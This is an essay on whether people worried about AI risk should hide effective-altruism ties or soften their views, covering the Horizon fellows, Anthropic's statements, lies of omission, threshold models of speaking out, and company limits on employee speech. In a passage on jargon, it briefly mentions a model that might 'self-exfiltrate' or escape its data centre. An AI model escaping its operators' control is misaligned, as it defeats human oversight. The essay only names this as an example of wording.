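*EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, by a blogger called Matt, describes how people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before FTX collapsed began to say they were "EA adjacent". The habit became so familiar that the staff of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made fun of it in a joke announcement, *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*. They wrote that they worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but weren't really members of the community.

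Matt thinks the collapse traumatised people. He says the movement had more than $40 billion behind it and lost over half in two or three days. Its members then assumed outsiders blamed them, though most outsiders barely knew the movement existed. Readers suggested other motives, such as disagreeing with the movement about AI or feeling let down by its leaders. One reader admitted it was hard to know their own reasons. They might tell themselves they were distancing themselves to persuade someone about AI safety, when they were really embarrassed to belong to something with low status.

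Since then the label has become a political target. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) reports that many people in the Trump administration think the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI. According to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026), official Defense Department accounts spread the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In September, Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported on an effort by Trump's allies to make Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

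Most voters have probably never heard of effective altruism. Technologists and political appointees are much more likely to know of it and to hold it against someone, so the label hurts researchers most with the people whose favour they are trying to keep by staying out of public view.

### The Horizon fellows

The best-known exposure of such ties is *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023 (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it had, in Bordelon's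 words, "effectively created in 2022". A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people who work in government offices.

The fellows were well placed. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

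Bordelon's sources included Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. They thought the network would draw Congress away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, and towards speculative ones. They also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. Stretton's objection would stand even if every fellow disclosed who funded them.

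The third complaint was about concealment. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

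The people involved rejected most of this. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to return any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own policy decisions and that senior staff always supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

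Much of the evidence for the network was already public. Bordelon found placements and biographies on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy stated on its own site that fellows would help to draft legislation. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a current total for Open Philanthropy's spending on the fellows. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Horizon's page about the programme no longer contained that language.

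Bordelon also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND and a well-known effective altruist. Alstott had attached a proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final. That may well be true, since people often ask readers not to circulate a draft, but the request looked bad in an article about hidden influence.

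Other outlets quickly picked up the story. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", a stronger claim than most of Bordelon's evidence supports. The left-wing network TYT (2023) emphasized the billionaires' involvement, and the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the billionaires left-wing. According to *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*, Bordelon wrote a series on the networks around AI safety and effective altruism.

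Horizon survived the exposure and evidently kept its access to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical article written about two years later, counts nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and says the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also took fellows. Another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page encouraging donations to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. We don't know how many offices quietly decided against taking a fellow. The Examiner's article does show that the suspicion lasted, since it repeats Stretton's accusation and asks whether a fellow helped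 to shape a senator's bill on chip exports.

### Anthropic's leaders and an easy question

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology," and added that she thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

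In reply, the pseudonymous critic burner2 (2025) listed many connections in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's first organisations, and had recently joined Anthropic. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company. burner2 accepted that the Amodeis needn't call themselves effective altruists, but thought it dishonest to imply that the ties were weak. The evasion made burner2 less confident that Anthropic would be honest when more was at stake.

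Many readers agreed, and some were blunter. One found a 2017 wedding page on which the couple had described themselves as excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting someone's wedding page was unfair. One of them added that people he had wanted to hire for leadership roles in the movement had declined because they didn't want strangers scrutinizing their personal lives on its forum.

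An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave the most useful defence. He thought the quotations were misleading about the company and wouldn't have said them himself. But he pointed out that journalists can make almost anyone look hypocritical by setting old statements beside new ones. He also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, which gives its leaders an honest reason not to speak for the movement. A reader of Matt's essay doubted that Askell was hiding anything, since her own website shows that she took the pledge.

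None of the quoted answers is a flat denial of a connection, and Daniela Amodei may sincerely not identify with the term. But she told a reporter that she wasn't an expert when he could easily find out whom she had married, and the answer drew more attention to the tie than a plain acknowledgement would have. Matt suggests she could have said that her husband was prominent in the movement, that her own involvement went no further than donating to effective charities, and that she was focused on developing safe AI. That would have kept some distance from the movement and given burner2 little to write about.

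She later came closer to this, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology but has no political affiliation. The gap between the company's language and the public record still invites suspicion. Madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives of Anthropic are on the public list of people who took the pledge. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, described the movement's influence on AI as "previously kept well hidden", although the list was open to anyone.

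### When discovery costs more than disclosure

Matt calls hiding ties to effective altruism a case where "the coverup is worse than the crime". Whether he is right about a particular person depends first on how likely discovery is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone would lose 1 unit of reputation by disclosing a tie, and 3 if she hid it and was found out. She then loses less on average by hiding it only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the chance is 5% a year, the total chance passes one in three after eight years.

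Dario Amodei's name is on a public list, so the chance that someone will discover his tie is close to 100%. A student who once went to three meetups could probably keep them secret for life. But the chance of discovery rises as a career advances. Reporters don't investigate students, but Bordelon looked into the fellows because they had reached offices that were writing AI laws. Someone who hides a tie to gain influence is therefore most likely to be found out if they gain it.

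One of Pham's readers had removed their surname from their forum account. They were open about effective altruism in person, but they saw perhaps a 5% chance that the movement's reputation would worsen and they would later want a job outside it. They called the change a "tail-risk insurance policy" and admitted that most readers could fairly easily work out the surname anyway. Removing it might get them past an employer's quick search, but it wouldn't protect them from a journalist, and they might have to explain the missing surname to one who found the account.

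The harm from discovery also depends on how the tie relates to the job. A civil servant who works on road safety and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities has nothing to explain to her manager. But a fellow who drafts AI rules for a senator while a foundation with ties to AI companies pays her salary has reason to tell him, because he may want to allow for it when weighing her advice. If she tells him before she starts, he can decide which bills she should work on, but if he learns it from Politico, he may question even her good memos.

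What she said matters at least as much. Matt thinks it is fine to drop the label, leave the forum and talk about AI safety without mentioning effective altruism. He thinks the trouble starts when someone asks directly. A person who has never raised the subject can still answer truthfully. If she declines to answer, she may look guarded, but she hasn't lied. If she denies the tie, anyone who finds it will also know she lied. In the illustration above, if that raised the harm from discovery from 3 to 10, with a 5% yearly chance of discovery, the expected harm of denial would exceed its benefit by the third year.

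Disclosure may also do less harm than people fear. Pham was in contact with an AI governance organisation that took money from Open Philanthropy. It had always been open about its funding and its founders' ties to effective altruism. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back, and many people blamed effective altruists on the board. Pham expected the organisation to suffer, but its leaders said that contacts outside the movement came to them for help making sense of the news. This is one organisation's account of itself, and anyone who had stopped trusting it probably wouldn't have asked for help. Still, its contacts had known about the ties for years, so they had no reason to feel deceived when the news broke.

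### What nobody needs to announce

Pham goes further, arguing that people who owe something to the movement should say so for its sake. If everyone whose work goes well avoids mentioning effective altruism, the public will hear of it mainly through scandals. Pham compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each person protects herself by staying quiet but the label gets worse for all of them. The few who stay visible become "tokens", whose actions outsiders treat as typical.

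That is a reason for people to be generous, but it doesn't give the public a right to know. One reader of Pham's essay accepted that open support would be good for the movement but thought it could still be the wrong choice for a politician. He might do more good by using the movement's ideas without crediting it, as long as he didn't deceive anyone about his links. Another reader thought the ideas would spread better without a brand, because people who would accept an argument about cost-effectiveness may reject it once they hear where it came from. This reader would say that effective altruism had influenced them, but would not call themselves "an EA".

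Most people don't list their friends, reading or charitable giving when they apply for a job, and employers don't expect them to. Similarly, a researcher who met her closest friends at an effective altruism conference doesn't have to tell a reporter about her social life. But if the reporter is writing about who funds AI policy research, and an effective altruist foundation funds hers, she should tell him.

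One participant in the same debate found the secrecy odd for another reason. This person sorted people into allies, competitors and others, and felt obliged to be truthful to everyone except competitors, but fully open only with allies. To this participant, some people who hid their ties seemed to count their own government employers as competitors. "I think that would change the frame of how I went to work," the participant wrote.

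## Whether silence misleads people

A researcher may keep her friendships and her charitable giving private. It is harder to justify keeping quiet about a belief that AI could kill everyone, because that belief concerns other people's lives as well as her own. Critics of low profiles object on moral grounds that someone who knows of a danger and implies that things are normal deceives the people who rely on her. They also argue that officials will underrate a danger if worried experts keep quiet, because officials judge it partly by how worried the experts seem.

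Silence can mislead people without being dishonest. An engineer who refuses every interview deceives nobody, but a senator who never hears from a worried engineer may conclude that engineers aren't worried. A lie can also be wrong without misleading anyone, as when a researcher lies to a reporter who doesn't believe her.

### Lying and cowardice

Connor Leahy, who headed the AI start-up Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe (Gabriel Alfour) made the moral complaint bluntly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023). They had discussed a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and they say too many of these people reasoned in the same way. Those people thought that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would be great but wasn't feasible, so they should argue for something that was.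 They thought that also asking for a stop would make listeners take the feasible proposal less seriously, so they should be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Gabe argue that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever their intent. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They say many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly but privately believed that a saner world would stop AGI progress at once. When Leahy and Gabe called for a stop, people told them that most of the field disagreed.

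They also argue that someone should be honest even if she expects honesty to raise the chance of catastrophe. Most of their reasons for this seemingly absolute rule are about consequences. They say tactical speech has more unintended effects than people expect, that it hurts potential allies, and that junior people copy what leaders and funders do. They admit that honest people will suffer in the short term, but believe that coordinated honesty would delay dangerous AI far longer than any scaling policy. Someone who expects honesty to raise the chance of catastrophe in the end doesn't share that forecast, so she needs another reason to be honest.

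The essay *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* has an example that suggests how misleading people can wrong them. Suppose you rob a bank, give the money to a friend and tell him you won it at poker. He may be better off, but if he would have objected to stolen money, you have taken away his chance to refuse it. Similarly, a researcher might tell a senator only about bioweapons because she thinks this will get him to vote the right way. She has then decided for him what he should care about, which wrongs him even if the vote turns out well.

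### What counts as deceiving someone

The researcher who thinks the AI race could well kill everyone would be lying by anyone's definition if she told the reporter that extinction is science fiction.

If she softens her view, whether she says something false depends on her wording. Someone who thinks disaster is likely but calls the risks "unlikely" has said something false. If she says instead that companies should manage the risks of AI responsibly, that is true. But he asked how dangerous the race is, and she chose that sentence to make him think "not very". Leahy and Gabe would call that a lie, and most people would at least call it misleading.

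Omission is harder to judge. One reader of Leahy and Gabe's post objected that people don't normally use the word "lie" for hiding a belief, and that lies of omission aren't obviously as bad as other lies. The reader also saw nothing dishonest in supporting a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference for $20. By that test, a researcher who would like to stop the AI race can honestly praise scaling policies, as long as she doesn't imply that she thinks they are enough.

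*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two writers, defines lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers a colleague who confidently sets himself a fifth deadline after missing four, and an honest employee who repeats her group's bad arguments without noticing that they are bad. The definition may help people decide whom to listen to, but it is a poor basis for blame, since someone can meet it while sincerely saying what she thinks. Selecting which truths to tell can't be enough to count as deception either. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good.

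By a narrower test, a speaker misleads her listener only if she expects him to come away with a false belief about something he is relying on her for. A researcher who declines to comment doesn't mislead a reporter, but one who talks about testing instead of answering his question does if she expects him to mistake that for her answer. A researcher whom nobody has asked usually doesn't mislead anyone by staying silent, unless her job gives people reason to treat her silence as an answer. For example, if a ministry pays a scientist to list the dangers of AI and she leaves out the one she fears most, the ministry will reasonably assume that she doesn't fear it.

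Another reader of the post described a real case. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a US Senate committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

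The reader considered this a lie of omission. In Altman's defence, Blumenthal had just brought up the statement that Altman was supposedly hiding, and it was Blumenthal who turned to jobs. But Altman's second answer was much vaguer than his earlier words, and senators at a hearing rely on the witness. The reader thought that anyone who puts the chance of doom at 10% should say so fully when an elected government asks. That demand is much more modest than Leahy and Gabe's and easier to defend.

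### The right to say nothing

The usual reply to the moral complaint is that nobody is obliged to share every opinion with the public. *On Lies and Liars* accepts this for private life, and even defends lying to people who pry into whether a celebrity is gay. A belief about human extinction isn't private, because it also concerns the listener. But that doesn't mean everyone who holds the belief must announce it. A person can avoid deceiving others by saying nothing, and a duty to inform them would have no obvious limit.

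Many people would accept a duty to warn others when the danger is grave, warning them requires little sacrifice and nobody else will do it. The last condition rarely holds for AI risk today, since anyone who follows the news can find the warning. One more silent researcher therefore hides very little about the danger itself, though she does hide that she believes in it.

Critics can also be wrong about what a silent person believes. A reader asked Leahy and Gabe whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams thought that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, the reader worried, the new standard would lead to "accusations that genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". Leahy and Gabe's post gives this worry some support, because they write that some people, when pressed to state their beliefs publicly, turn out to want to keep racing. Those people may have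 been hiding something, but a critic who assumed they secretly wanted to stop would have been wrong.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words for it. OliviaJ had once made a similar complaint to Leahy and Gabe's, but became more sympathetic to people who work with the government after moving to Washington. This may be because outsiders underestimate the constraints on such people, or because newcomers to Washington pick up its habits.

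### Reading other people's calm

When a lecturer asks whether anyone has questions, a whole class of confused students may keep their hands down. Each sees the rest sitting quietly and concludes that the others understand. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, when many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. Silence leads to it only if people draw the wrong conclusion from that silence.

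*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner that seems to be an example of silence misleading people. Soares and other guests were dining with an elected official. When the guests made a cautious remark about Iran, the official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. The guests had been protecting the official from an idea the official already held, and they later told Soares they were surprised.

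Soares also says that many people in Washington think sceptics such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun represent the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals disagree. One of his readers helped write a report, mostly in 2023, and met strong resistance to including the word "extinction" or even "AGI". This reader says that by 2025, worried people in government were finding each other, and entire offices shared the concern.

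*On Lies and Liars* similarly says that it is hard to admit the race is dangerous because people's true opinions "are not common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Private advice is bad at producing common knowledge. A researcher who briefs 100 officials separately may convince all of them, but each could still believe that the other 99 would laugh. If she says the same thing at a public hearing, each official also knows that the others have heard it.

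The evidence for pluralistic ignorance about AI is thin. It consists of anecdotes, mostly from people who campaign for candour. A proper test would be to ask officials and researchers what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe, then compare the answers. If most experts think extinction is very unlikely, officials would be right to infer that from the experts' calm.

### One person in a hundred

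In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how much can depend on a single person. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose 100 researchers all privately worry about extinction, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks out first, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak. Then the one with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

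If one researcher becomes slightly more cautious, so that her threshold rises from 1 to 2, the boldest researcher still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, and the other 99 stay silent. An official would see a united profession in the first case and a lone crank in the second, even though the researchers' beliefs are identical and their willingness to speak is nearly the same.

| Thresholds of the 100 researchers | How many speak | How many speak if one silent researcher decides to speak regardless |
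|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 99 | 100 | nobody is silent |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on to 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 0 for one researcher, 10 for all the others | 1 | 2 |

If only the boldest of 100 researchers has spoken publicly, whether the others join depends on their thresholds, meaning how many people must have spoken before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on, any silent researcher who speaks up will bring in the other 98. If everyone but the boldest has a threshold of 10, one who speaks up alone will bring in nobody, and nine would have to speak together before the rest followed. A silent researcher can't see her colleagues' thresholds, so she can't tell which situation she is in. A group that signs a statement on the same day can reach a threshold that none of its members could reach alone.

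The model leaves out a lot. It gives everyone equal weight, so a student has as much effect as a Nobel laureate. It assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, though most researchers know the opinions of only a few colleagues. It also keeps the thresholds fixed, but an alarming new AI system could lower everybody's threshold at once, and an early speaker who embarrassed herself could raise them. One of Soares's readers thought that attitudes in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares gave more of the credit to people who had spent years speaking bluntly to members of Congress.

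We also can't tell from the model whether it is good for people to speak. Granovetter's own example was a riot. If the 100 researchers actually disagreed about AI, the same process could make them appear to agree.

### Waiting for the right moment

People who stay silent for strategic reasons usually have a theory about how opinion will develop. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* sets the moral question aside and argues that such theories are almost always worthless. To plan a statement's effect, a person would have to know which audiences matter, who will repeat it, how opponents will twist it, and how others will respond in turn, when many of these people are making plans of their own.

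The essay gives the slogan "Defund the Police" as an example from outside AI. Activists adopted it in 2020, partly hoping that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Republicans then attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and it hurt the reforms. Those activists had exaggerated for effect, but the essay predicts the same trouble when people understate their views.

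On AI, the essay argues that effective altruists spent years hedging to prepare the public for stronger claims. Then public interest in AI surged almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without any such preparation. According to the essay, the hedging had done little to change what others were willing to hear, but it had left the movement less ready to make its own case. The essay acknowledges that this account relies on hindsight, that the credibility people built in those years mostly seems to have helped, and that members of the movement never agreed on how great the danger was. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prompted the essay by accusing effective altruists of playing "eleven-dimensional chess" with the Overton window. He later called his post sloppy and said he thought the movement's net effect on AI risk was probably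 positive, though he was highly uncertain.

The effects of a blunt interview are as hard to foresee as the effects of silence. But the essay argues that people who speak plainly at least learn which objections keep coming up and who really agrees with them. Someone who waits for a better moment can always say that it hasn't come yet, whatever happens. The essay leaves open how far its advice applies to legislative negotiation, diplomacy and professional campaigns, where people get quick feedback on their tactics. Many of the people who keep a low profile want to work in those fields.

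### Speaking without embarrassment

Soares thinks that people worried about AI are dismissed partly because of how they talk about it. Listeners pick up on social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as a serious and widely shared concern. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most-cited researchers don't.

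The essay originally advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". The commenter Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. It also becomes harder for them to say that they don't find the belief obvious and ask why she holds it. Buck recommended stating one's concerns plainly while marking which claims are easier to accept. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is simpler to believe than that an AI might want to take our things. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty, and changed the wording.

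Buck's objection is also relevant to honesty, because people learn from a speaker's manner as well as her words. A researcher who sounds certain about a claim that specialists dispute misleads her listener into thinking the matter is settled, while someone who softens her view misleads him in the opposite direction. Appeals to authority have a similar weakness because, as another reader pointed out, policymakers hear contradictory claims about AI all the time. A speaker who cites Nobel laureates still has to be able to explain the danger herself.

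One commenter, who wrote from the perspective of a 25% chance of AI catastrophe, could not honestly tell officials that "this is ridiculous and should stop", because at those odds a badly designed stop could make many possible futures worse. The commenter compared demanding a stop to what leftists in Iran did when they confidently demanded an end to the shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Another reader answered that people with such nuanced views often leave outsiders thinking that they oppose stopping, when they would gladly stop if someone could do it well. The commenter admitted making this mistake and now tries to say more often that they wish people just wouldn't build AI systems this risky. A researcher can easily tell an official both that she wishes the race would stop and that she isn't sure how to stop it safely.

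### A modest bill

Soares's longest-running disagreement is with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares, who wanted a different bill, describes it unflatteringly as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that.

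The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that they had never understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He thought the bill's modesty had encouraged that misunderstanding, because people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

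People judge how worried someone is by the size of the remedy she proposes, so a modest bill could mislead a legislator even if every sentence in it is true. But Cruz and Vance might have said the same things about a bolder bill. Soares accepts that he and his friend each saw the events as support for what they already believed, so the events couldn't settle the argument.

One commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill aimed directly at extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He remembers telling the drafters at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warns that this memory could be hindsight. If he remembers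 correctly, his friend wanted a law, while Soares also wanted legislators to hear what the drafters feared.

The drafters didn't have to deceive anyone to propose a modest bill. They could ask for safety reports and say openly that they feared much worse than reports could prevent, like the campaigner who asks for $15 an hour and says she would prefer $20. Another reader made a similar point about climate change, that people can demand an end to most emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. Being open in this way would answer the moral complaint, but it wouldn't remove the political risk, since opponents could quote the drafters' fears against the bill.

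### What the endorsements can prove

Soares's main evidence that blunt talk works is the praise he collected for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. Soares also reached people through remote personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Most of this group gave solid endorsements. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and there were also refusals from elected officials and people working in AI.

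He is open about these failures, but his numbers are weak evidence. Five out of seven is a high rate, but even if the seven had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. There is no reliable count for the people he reached through connections, because the table that he and Yudkowsky kept of their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". The forum curator who featured the essay called its argument "only moderately convincing", because a publisher collects the strongest quotations rather than the most typical.

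A handful of endorsements is enough to support the narrower claim that some respectable people will publicly back a blunt warning about extinction. The endorsements can also help correct pluralistic ignorance, because each worried official learns that others are worried too. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept.

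The endorsements can't show that blunt talk works better than careful talk, because nobody sent the same people a milder book. They also can't show that the endorsers agree with the title, since people often recommend a book because they think others should read it. The friend also noted that the endorsements came in 2025 and don't prove that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023. The officials who gave private praise but declined to comment might have been hiding real concern or only being polite to an author.

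### Signing what one doesn't believe

A joint letter seems the obvious solution if researchers are each waiting for the others to speak. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Many readers assumed that the experts who signed it expected a pause and shared the fear, expressed in the letter, of losing control of civilisation.

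For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

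People signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped the letter would get attention. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Many were more concerned about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies than about extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had judged it as a whole.

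The study was a course project without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not contribute. The interviews took place after the letter had drawn heavy criticism, which may have encouraged some signatories to distance themselves from it. But the interviewees approved how the students represented them, and even a few people like Vardi show that a signature is poor evidence of what the signatory believes.

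In Granovetter's model, each signature counts as one more person who has spoken, and the next researcher may sign because she thinks hundreds of colleagues fear extinction. If many of them signed for other reasons, the letter may have replaced officials' false belief that almost no experts worry about extinction with a false belief that nearly all the signatories do. By Leahy and Gabe's definition, Vardi might even count as a liar, since anyone could have predicted that readers would take his signature as agreement.

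A shorter letter would give signatories less to disagree with, and an organiser could print a sentence from each of them beside their name. Without these sentences, a reader of the list couldn't have known that Vardi, who told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", held different views from James Koppel, a software researcher who thinks that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity is enough reason not to build powerful AI.

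## What researchers inside AI companies can say

An academic who signs a letter about AI mostly has to worry about what her colleagues will think. A researcher at a frontier AI company also has to worry about her employer, which can dismiss her and may have paid her partly in shares. If a reporter asks her whether the AI race is dangerous, she may need her employer's permission to answer.

### Contracts, press offices and colleagues

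AI companies reasonably expect staff to keep quiet about unreleased models, but some have also asked them to promise not to criticise the company. This promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, covers opinions as well as secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign one that would have lasted for life. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

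Companies also review what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over papers and social media posts from about 2022, as they began to sell products. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. The former employee thought this affected which projects people were willing to start, in which case the review process keeps some research from being done at all.

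In a 2025 debate on the forum LessWrong, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that large companies let staff talk to journalists only as long as they trust those staff not to cause alarming headlines. An employee who causes one will probably not get permission again. Press departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and hosts have their own reason not to annoy the company, because they will want to interview its other employees. Nanda thought that giving interviews without permission was a much bigger offence than posting something provocative online, even if the post went viral.

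Nanda also mentioned that jargon helps. An employee can say that a model might "self-exfiltrate", which is harder to turn into a hostile headline than saying it might escape from the data centre. Specialists will understand the term, but most of the public won't. Nanda was describing large companies in general, not quoting Google's rules, and other companies may be stricter or more relaxed.

Some of the pressure to stay quiet comes from colleagues. One participant in the debate felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while working at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

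### A request to employees

Ishual and Bagiński started the debate by asking employees of AI companies to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the current race. They did not ask these employees to resign or to call the race insane. An employee could say that she would prefer everyone to stop until somebody knew how to build such systems safely, and that her work at the company was a second choice in case nobody stopped. She could even say that she wanted her own company to win if there had to be a race. Ishual and Bagiński's test was whether her colleagues could tell if she preferred the ban or the race.

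They also asked influential employees to press their companies to allow such statements without retaliation, and to say publicly if their company refused. They wanted everyone else to praise people who join AI companies and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join and stay silent.

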